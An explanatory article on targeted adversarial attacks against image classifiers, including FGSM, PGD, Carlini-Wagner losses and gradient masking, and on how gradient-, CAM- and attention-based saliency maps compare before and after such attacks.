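# Targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers and their effect on saliency maps

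## What adversarial examples and saliency maps are

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a photograph collection that much of this research uses. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand. For example, the classifier might have to label a photograph of a dog "ostrich", and any other mistake counts as a failure. Saliency maps, which come from a different line of work, are heatmaps that score how much each region of a picture counts towards a class. People use them to check whether the classifier relied on the object or on something irrelevant in the background.

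Adversarial examples and saliency maps are also both computed mainly from the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. An attacker uses this gradient to decide which way to change each pixel, and most saliency methods turn it into a picture.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. Here, $x$ stands for the whole list.

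A neural network passes $x$ through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer below using weights fixed during training. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. If three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 0, their probabilities are 88%, 12% and just under 1%. If the second logit then rises from 3 to 6 and the others stay the same, the first class's probability falls to 27%, although its logit is still 5. A class's probability can therefore fall sharply without any loss of evidence for that class, so it matters throughout whether a result concerns logits or probabilities.

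The gradient of a class score, $\partial S_c / \partial x$, is a list as long as the image. Each entry gives the rate at which $S_c$ rises or falls when one pixel value changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients for training, finds all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Close to the original image they predict the effect of a change $\delta$:

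$$S_c(x+\delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this approximation to explain how a network classifies an image. They pointed out that large entries mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Attackers look for such pixels too. The first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks appeared in the same month.

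### Targets, budgets and access

An altered image is $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The correct class of $x$ is called the source class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two goals an attacker can have. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model labels $x'$ as a specific incorrect class $t$ chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any incorrect label. Every successful targeted attack therefore also meets the untargeted goal, and an attacker with enough time could run a targeted attack for each incorrect label and keep the result closest to the original image.

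A norm of the perturbation $\delta$ measures how close an adversarial example is to the original image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the maximum allowed value of one of these norms.

Authors commonly write L∞ budgets as fractions of 255 because image files usually store each color value as an integer from 0 to 255. If a pixel's red value is 120, a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change it to anything from 116 to 124, and a budget of 8/255 to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the range from dark to full brightness. The same limit applies to the green and blue values and to every other pixel. The result must still be a valid image, so a value of 253 can rise only to 255. The review *Adversarial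 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual fix, which is to clip values that fall outside the valid range.

An L2 budget caps the total size of a perturbation, and the attacker chooses how to distribute it. With $\varepsilon = 3$ on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker could drive nine values from black to full brightness (since $\sqrt{9} = 3$) or shift all 150,528 values by about 2/255 each. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 12. A budget therefore means little unless the norm and dataset are also given. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a budget of 0.25, or about 64/255, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They defended the size on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them easily. The same perturbation size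 would be obvious in a photograph. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm measures what a human eye notices, but they use both, along with a count of altered pixels, because earlier work did.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs, or may know only roughly what kind of network it is and what data it was trained on. The standard black-box method is to build the adversarial example on a substitute model, to which the attacker has full access, and then try it on the real target. If it works there, the attack has transferred. For a targeted attack, transfer means that the second model outputs the attacker's chosen label, which is a much stricter requirement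 than making any mistake.

### A short history, 2013 to 2017

Battista Biggio and others had already used gradients to attack machine-learning classifiers in 2012 and 2013. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and their attack was a targeted one. For an image $x$ and a chosen label $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce that label:

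$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ the number of pixel values. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network. They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for label $l$. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is small when the label has high probability. They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS and searched over the weighting. The method made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps.

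Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly legible. The classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero, so size alone does not explain the errors. Szegedy and colleagues also found that networks with different architectures or different training images misclassified many of the same adversarial images. They counted any misclassification, so this result concerns untargeted transfer, even though the attack that made the images was targeted.

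L-BFGS was slow. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a year later, needs a single gradient. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives its two forms side by side, with $L$ for the loss and $y$ for the correct label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t)) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

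The untargeted form of the fast gradient sign method increases the loss for the correct label, while the targeted form decreases the loss for the target label. Both use only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down. The field's best-known image, a panda that the network GoogLeNet labels a gibbon, came from the untargeted form, so "gibbon" was not chosen in advance. On MNIST, with a large $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, the single step produced an 89.4% error rate in a type of network that otherwise misclassified about 1% of test digits.

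Several small gradient steps make a better attack than a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference attack. PGD repeatedly takes a small gradient step on the image, then brings the result back within the allowed budget. The paper also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training. The network learns from adversarial examples that PGD generates against it during training, with the aim of minimising the loss on the worst perturbation the attack can find. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In 2017, the paper's best networks reached 89% robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so even very small photographs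 were already much harder to defend than digits.

### Saliency maps from gradients

A saliency method takes an image and a class and returns a score for each pixel or region. There are no known correct scores to check these against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain that when a map looks odd, the fault may lie in the method or in the network, and that they could not devise an experiment to tell the two apart. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that a map is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5.

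The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues takes the gradient of the class score, drops the signs and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel:

$$M_c(i,j) = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,j,\text{colour}}} \right|$$

The class enters through $S_c$, so "dog" and "ostrich" each have their own map of the same photograph, whichever of them the classifier outputs. The choice of the logit over the probability is deliberate. Differentiating the softmax gives

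$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

which mixes in the gradients of all the other classes and shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1. A map drawn from the probability would fade just when the classifier was most certain.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, say that pixel-level gradient maps for different classes look nearly identical. But their cat-and-dog examples use guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, compared several methods on photographs with two objects and found that guided backpropagation separated the classes worst. Plain gradient maps may therefore differ more between classes than *Grad-CAM* suggests.

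Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the pixel value itself:

$$M_c(i) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what pixel $i$ contributes to the score, and it depends on the class in the same way as the plain gradient. But a pixel with value 0 never shows up in the map, so if black is 0, a black ball on a white background stays dark however much the classifier relies on it. The photograph's own edges also appear in the map, as Smilkov and colleagues warn. An adversarial example is almost identical to the original photograph, so their two maps can resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the network.

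Gradients have a further weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with one variable. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'_0$ (for images, usually an all-black one) and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual image:

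$$M_c(i) = (x_i - x'_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x'_0 + \alpha(x - x'_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. The scores always add up to $F_c(x) - F_c(x'_0)$. In practice, the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations. The map depends on which class's output $F_c$ one chooses. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ as an output between 0 and 1, whereas Sarpong and Commey use the logit for all such methods, so "integrated gradients" may explain different quantities in different papers. With a black baseline, black pixels again score zero.

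SmoothGrad deals with noise. Raw gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates over tiny distances. They moved an image along a random direction so short that both ends looked the same and the classifier stayed correct throughout, and the derivatives at a single pixel still swung considerably. Their method averages the map over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

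$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Fifty noisy copies were enough for SmoothGrad, with noise at 10% to 20% of the pixel range. This is 25 to 51 steps out of 255, several times an attack budget of 8/255. SmoothGrad can be applied to any gradient-based map, and its output depends on the class only as much as that map does. The evidence that it improves the maps is visual. Its inventors looked through 200 images and judged the results more coherent.

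### Maps from inside the network

Convolutional networks keep a rough spatial layout until late in the computation. Each late layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids (often 14 by 14) that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that in one kind of network these grids yield a saliency map almost for free. If the network sums each feature map $A^k$ over all positions and computes the logit as a weighted sum of the results, with weights $w_k^c$, then

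$$S_c = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The class activation map (CAM) $M_c$ splits the logit exactly among the positions, and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap. The heatmap differs visibly between classes. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. The weights are fixed after training, so a small change to the image can alter a class's CAM only by altering the feature maps.

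Most networks lack this convenient last layer, and fitting one means retraining. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, gets its weights from gradients instead:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of grid positions. Each feature map is weighted by its average gradient for the class, and the final step removes negative values, which are likely to belong to other classes. In a network built for CAM, the two sets of weights agree up to a constant factor.

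The heatmap depends on the class because each class weights the feature maps differently. Suppose two feature maps have values 4 and 1 at position P and 1 and 5 at position Q. If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.2, P scores 1.8 and Q scores −0.5, which the last step sets to 0. If the weights for "cat" are −0.2 and 0.5, P scores −0.3, which becomes 0, and Q scores 2.3. The same activations therefore highlight P for "dog" and Q for "cat". In Grad-CAM, unlike CAM, the weights also depend on the image, so a perturbation can change the heatmap through both the activations and the weights.

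### Attention in vision transformers

Vision transformers, the other main family of image classifiers, cut the picture into square patches and represent each as a vector called a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the network computes its logits from that token at the end. In every layer each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, and these weights, the attention, look like a ready-made saliency map. Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, combines them across layers. In the form that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives for images, one averages the attention matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ of layer $\ell$ over its parallel "heads", adds the identity matrix $I$ for the connection that carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies through the $L$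 layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$, laid out over the patches. *GMAR* (2025) leaves out the factors of $1/2$, which changes only the overall scale.

This formula doesn't include the class, so an image's rollout map is the same for "dog" as for "ostrich". Rollout tracks what reaches the class token, but not how the last layer uses it. A patch can also receive a lot of attention but matter little to the final class, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

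Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, proposed a class-specific alternative. It passes relevance scores back from the output for one class through the attention layers and skip connections, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. An illustration in *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) shows the method isolating one of two dogs in a photograph, while rollout and Grad-CAM produce more diffuse maps. A few chosen pictures are not enough to determine which method is more faithful, but how much each method's maps depend on the class follows from how the method works.

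### Three ways to compare maps before and after an attack

Suppose the classifier correctly labels the clean image $x$ as its source class $s$, and a targeted attack then makes it label the adversarial image $x'$ as the target class $t$. A class-specific method gives four maps, one for each class on each image, and there are three ways to pair them.

| Comparison | Before the attack | After the attack | What changes |
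|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | $M_s(x)$ | $M_t(x')$ | image and class |
| True class | $M_s(x)$ | $M_s(x')$ | image only |
| Target class | $M_t(x)$ | $M_t(x')$ | image only |

The predicted-class comparison matches what a user would meet in practice, since someone who does not know about the attack will ask for an explanation of whatever label came out. It is also the easiest to misread. Its difference has two parts:

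$$M_t(x') - M_s(x) = \big[M_t(x) - M_s(x)\big] + \big[M_t(x') - M_t(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the maps of two classes on one clean photograph, as with the dome and the palace, and involves no attack. If the heatmap moves from the dog to the grass behind it, the perturbation may have caused the shift, or the map for "ostrich" may have highlighted the grass before the attack. Only the target-class comparison can distinguish these two explanations. The true-class comparison tests whether the regions that supported "dog" still do so once the classifier has stopped outputting it.

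Attention rollout doesn't use the class to compute its map, so all three comparisons are the same. The map can still change, since attention depends on the image, but nobody can attribute the change to either class.

Pixel-level gradients need a further control: random noise of the same size as the attack. Smilkov and colleagues found that these gradients can fluctuate strongly under random changes too small to see, so we should expect almost any perturbation to cause some difference between $M_s(x)$ and $M_s(x')$.

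## How a targeted projected gradient descent attack is built

Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats a targeted attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss for the target label $t$ as small as possible, while staying within the budget and the range of valid pixel values:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

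The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log P_t$. It is 0 when the target class's probability, $P_t$, is 1, and it grows without limit as $P_t$ approaches 0. The SecML-Torch software library's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* presents the targeted problem alongside the untargeted one, which has the same constraints but maximises the loss for the correct label.

Because the attacker fixes the budget in advance, a perturbation that uses half of it is no better than one that uses all of it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) contrast fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 was a minimum-norm attack.

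### The algorithm line by line

For an L∞ budget, PGD repeats a few simple operations:

1. Start from the original image, with $\delta = 0$, or add noise by drawing each $\delta_i$ at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the classifier on $x+\delta$, compute the loss for label $t$, and backpropagate to get the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x+\delta, t)$.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
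4. Project back into the budget. Any $\delta_i$ above $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon$, and any below $-\varepsilon$ becomes $-\varepsilon$.
5. Clip $x+\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Return to line 2 until the steps run out or the classifier outputs $t$.

Line 3 is the targeted fast gradient sign method with a smaller step. Line 5 cannot make the perturbation exceed the budget, because each pixel's original value is valid and so line 5 can only move the pixel back towards it.

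In *NanoPGD*, Matan Ben-Tov implements the algorithm in one short Python function and runs it on a single photograph of his dog. The classifier was the top-ranked network in timm, a library of image models, in February 2025. Before the attack, it gave "Walker hound" a probability of 28% and "Persian cat" 0.02%, which ranked 894th out of 1,000 classes. The attack used 100 steps of 1/255, a budget of 5/255 and no random start, and took under a minute. Afterwards, the classifier gave "Persian cat" 97.35% and every other class at most 0.06%.

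It is easy to apply the budget to the wrong values, because most classifiers rescale the colours before the first layer. Ben-Tov puts this rescaling inside the function he differentiates, so the budget applies to the actual pixel values. If he had attacked the rescaled image, a budget of 5/255 would have allowed a different amount of visible change.

Two adversarial images with the same perturbation budget and the same wrong label can differ greatly in confidence, depending on when the attack stops. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier predicts the target class leaves that class's score barely above the next highest. Ben-Tov's function always runs all 100 steps, and the target's lead keeps growing. The last image is not always the best one, because a step can make the loss worse. AttackBench, the test framework that Cinà and colleagues describe, records the best perturbation an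 attack found within its compute limit, which many libraries fail to do.

### A worked example with four pixels

A small example uses an image of four grey pixels, all at 0.50, and a linear classifier with two classes. Only the logit gap, the target's logit minus the source's, matters here. It starts at −0.5, so the classifier predicts the source class. Raising each pixel separately by one unit would change the gap by 4, −2, 3 and −3, respectively. The budget is $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the step size is $\alpha = 0.02$.

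At the start, the target's probability is $1/(1+e^{0.5}) = 0.378$ and the source's is 0.622. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the source's probability times the weights with their signs reversed, or $(-2.49,\ 1.24,\ -1.87,\ 1.87)$. The attacker steps against the gradient, raising the first and third pixels and lowering the other two, each by 0.02. Each change raises the gap, for a total increase of $0.02 \times (4+2+3+3) = 0.24$.

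| Step | Pixels | Logit gap | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48 | −0.26 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.54, 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.525 |

A full third step would put every pixel 0.06 away from its original value. The projection cuts this back to 0.05, and the gap ends at $-0.5 + 0.05 \times 12 = +0.10$, so the label flips. Further steps change nothing, because every pixel is already at the 0.05 limit.

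Random noise would rarely flip the label. There are 16 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by the full 0.05, and only one of them works. If just the least important pixel moves the wrong way, the gap only reaches −0.10. The minimum-norm perturbation can also be computed exactly in this example. The gap closes when $12\varepsilon = 0.5$, which gives a budget of about 0.042.

As with the fast gradient sign method, making the attack untargeted means replacing the minus sign in line 3 with a plus and $t$ with the correct label. With two classes, both versions take identical steps, because lowering the correct class's probability is the same as raising the target's. They usually take different steps when there are a thousand classes, because the targeted attack must raise one particular class's probability above those of the other 999.

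### What changes under an L2 budget

Under an L2 budget, the step and the projection both work on the perturbation as a whole:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

The step has a fixed length and follows the gradient itself, so influential pixels change more than others. If the perturbation becomes too long, the projection shrinks all its entries by the same factor.

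The perturbation in the example has an L2 length of 0.1. An L2 attack with that budget would change the pixels in proportion to their weights, by about 0.065, −0.032, 0.049 and −0.049. The gap would reach +0.12, slightly more than before, but the first pixel would change by more than the L∞ budget allows. An L∞ attack on a photograph tends to produce a faint, even pattern across the whole image, while an L2 attack changes pixels more where the gradient is large.

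### Older relatives of PGD

The example needed three steps only because each step was small. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step of 0.05 would have produced the same image. Taking that single step is the targeted form of the fast gradient sign method. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that helps at the original image can be wrong a few steps later. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient after every step.

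*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes a one-step attack on a target class and an iterative version of it. It suggests using either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability as the target. The iterative version caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases, but that figure counts all errors and does not show how often the network output the target label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) explains why an attacker might choose the least likely class. On a dataset with many similar classes, an untargeted attack may cause only a trivial mistake, whereas targeting the least likely class leads to errors such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

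The untargeted version of the repeated attack is the basic iterative method. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that it is the same algorithm as PGD with an L∞ budget. Mądry and colleagues mainly added the random start, repeated runs and a study of how reliably the method finds high-loss images.

Carlini and Wagner built a minimum-norm attack instead. For L2 they minimise

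$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $f$ is positive until the classifier outputs the target label, and $c$ sets how much the label matters relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the attack leaves the image alone. If it is too large, the first steps rush towards the target and settle on a larger change than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest $c$ that still succeeded, which they located by binary search.

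They also avoided clipping by writing each pixel of the altered image as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any value of $w_i$. The optimiser adjusts $w_i$. The method is thorough but slow. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, whereas Ben-Tov used 100.

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, unlike those in earlier work, were so small that saving the image could undo them, because saving rounds each value to a whole number of 255ths. They therefore rounded every result, and where this broke the attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. Rounding affects PGD less. When $\varepsilon$ is a whole number of 255ths, rounding cannot take a pixel outside the budget, although it can still weaken an attack that has only just succeeded.

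### Four losses an attacker can minimise

Cross-entropy is the standard loss because classifiers are trained with it. Three alternatives use the logits directly. The source class is $s$, the target class is $t$, and the $k$-th highest logit is $S_{(k)}$.

| Loss | Formula | Effect of its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log P_t$ | Raises the target and lowers its rivals, but fades once the target leads |
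| Target logit | $-S_t$ | Raises the target and ignores its rivals |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | $\max\big(\max_{i \ne t} S_i - S_t,\ -\kappa\big)$ | Raises the target against its strongest rival until the lead reaches $\kappa$ |
| Targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) | $\dfrac{S_s - S_t}{S_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(S_{(3)}+S_{(4)}\big)}$ | Raises the target against the source, whatever the scale of the logits |

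The target logit is the simplest loss, but it can waste part of the budget. In the four-pixel example, the second weight was −2. Suppose this is a weight of 1 for the target minus a weight of 3 for the source. The target-logit loss brightens this pixel because that raises the target's logit, even though the source's logit rises three times as fast. If the other three pixels move as before, the gap ends at −0.10 and the attack fails.

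The Carlini-Wagner margin avoids this by comparing the target's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss becomes flat as soon as the target leads, so the attack stops there. A higher $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by that margin, so the attacker can control confidence directly.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions on MNIST digits, with randomly chosen target classes. Attacks using the logit margin succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but their average change was about a quarter larger, at 4.35. When the margin was computed on probabilities instead of logits, only 44% of attempts succeeded.

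Most of this failure comes from the softmax. The gradient of $P_t$ has $P_t$ itself as a factor, so it is near zero at the start of the attack, when the target's probability is near zero. Taking the logarithm removes this factor, because the gradient of $-\log P_t$ is the gradient of $P_t$ divided by $-P_t$. Targeted cross-entropy therefore has a usable gradient at the start.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the DLR loss. If a classifier outputs logits of 5 for the source class, 4.5 for the target, and 2 and 1 for two other classes, the loss is $0.5/(5-1.5) = 0.14$. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes neither this loss nor any of the classifier's decisions, but it does change the cross-entropy and the logit margin.

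In a strictly targeted attack, the DLR loss can raise the target above the source while a third class scores higher than both, because its numerator compares the target only with the source. This doesn't matter for Croce and Hein, who count any wrong label as a success, but an attacker who needs one particular label has to check that the classifier outputs it.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

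Cross-entropy can be written as $-S_t + \log\sum_k e^{S_k}$. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne t} P_i\,\big(\nabla_x S_i - \nabla_x S_t\big)$$

The gradient sums one direction for each rival class, which lowers that rival's logit and raises the target's, weighted by the rival's current probability. At the start of an attack, the source class has most of the probability, so its direction dominates the sum. Once the target leads and all the rivals have low probabilities, the whole sum shrinks.

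With a single rival and a logit margin of $m$ in the target's favour, the rival's probability is

$$P_{\text{rival}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Logit Margin Matters* that it is about 2 in a billion at a margin of 20. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, although the image may still be far from the limit of its perturbation budget.

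PGD steps use only the sign of the gradient, or its direction under L2, so a small gradient does not by itself make the step small. It can still weaken the attack in two ways. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, very small gradient entries can round to zero, and the step then leaves those pixels unchanged. Many attacks also use momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one, so large early gradients can outweigh tiny later ones.

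Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 adversarial images on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the margin between the target class's logit and those of rival classes rose quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off. Further steps lowered all of these logits together. With the target-logit loss, the margin kept growing, although the rival classes' logits also rose.

Their simplest remedy is to divide all the logits by a constant $T$ before computing the cross-entropy. With $T = 5$, a margin of 20 becomes a margin of 4, and the rival's probability rises from 2 in a billion to 1.8%. The fading matters little to an attacker with white-box access who only wants the label to flip, because it begins after the flip. It matters more when attacking unseen models, where a larger margin helps the attack transfer.

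### Step size, iterations and restarts

An attack needs enough steps to move across its budget. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, they used steps of 2/255, taking seven in training and 20 in the hardest test. Seven such steps cover 14/255, enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget but not from one edge to the opposite one, which may be necessary after a random start.

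More computation made their attacks stronger, with diminishing returns. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under 20. On MNIST, increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Running the 40-step attack from 20 random starting points reduced it to 90.4%, twice the drop caused by the extra 60 steps.

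A restart helps when a run gets stuck at an image that no small step can improve. To examine this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different images but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture fit the networks they tested, but it did not hold for defended networks in general.

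Running an attack for too few steps can make a defence look more robust than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises an evaluation that used ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. Such an attack reaches the edge of its budget only if every step goes in the same direction, which leaves no steps for corrections. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) cites earlier work showing that targeted attacks need far more steps to converge than untargeted ones, so they are especially easy to stop too early.

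*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study on pictures of clothing, used ordinary settings for untargeted PGD, with 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, a random start and three restarts. It counted an image as robust only if all three runs failed. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which is reassuring for this small network but does not prove that the attack found the worst image. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD usually stops improving after a few steps, even when a better-adjusted attack would go further.

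The success of an attack also depends on the software library used to run it. SecML-Torch ran targeted PGD with identical settings through three libraries. Two of them got all five test images classified as "dog", while the third succeeded on only one. Five images are too few to generalize from, but Cinà and colleagues found the same problem in a comparison of 102 attacks. They scored each attack by how closely it matched the best result of any attack at every budget. On CIFAR-10, one attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

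### When masked gradients make an attack fail

PGD can also fail when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient does not help find them, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose someone defends the four-pixel classifier by rounding every pixel to the nearest 0.05 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.50 then has no effect, so the gradient and its sign are both zero, and PGD never changes the image. An evaluator would record a perfect defence, even though the adversarial image from the worked example, with pixels at 0.55 and 0.45, passes through the rounding unchanged and still gets the target label.

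*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes of gradient masking in defences. Some defences use operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed on one run is unreliable for the next. A third group chains together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

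The attacker handles each cause differently. For rounding, the attacker runs the classifier normally but treats the rounding as having no effect during backpropagation. In the example, this restores the original weights, and the attack again reaches 0.55 and 0.45 in three steps. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For long chains, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable whose gradient doesn't vanish or explode.

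Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. On ImageNet, they used targeted attacks with random target classes because they considered mislabelling a German shepherd as a Doberman too minor an error to count as a failure.

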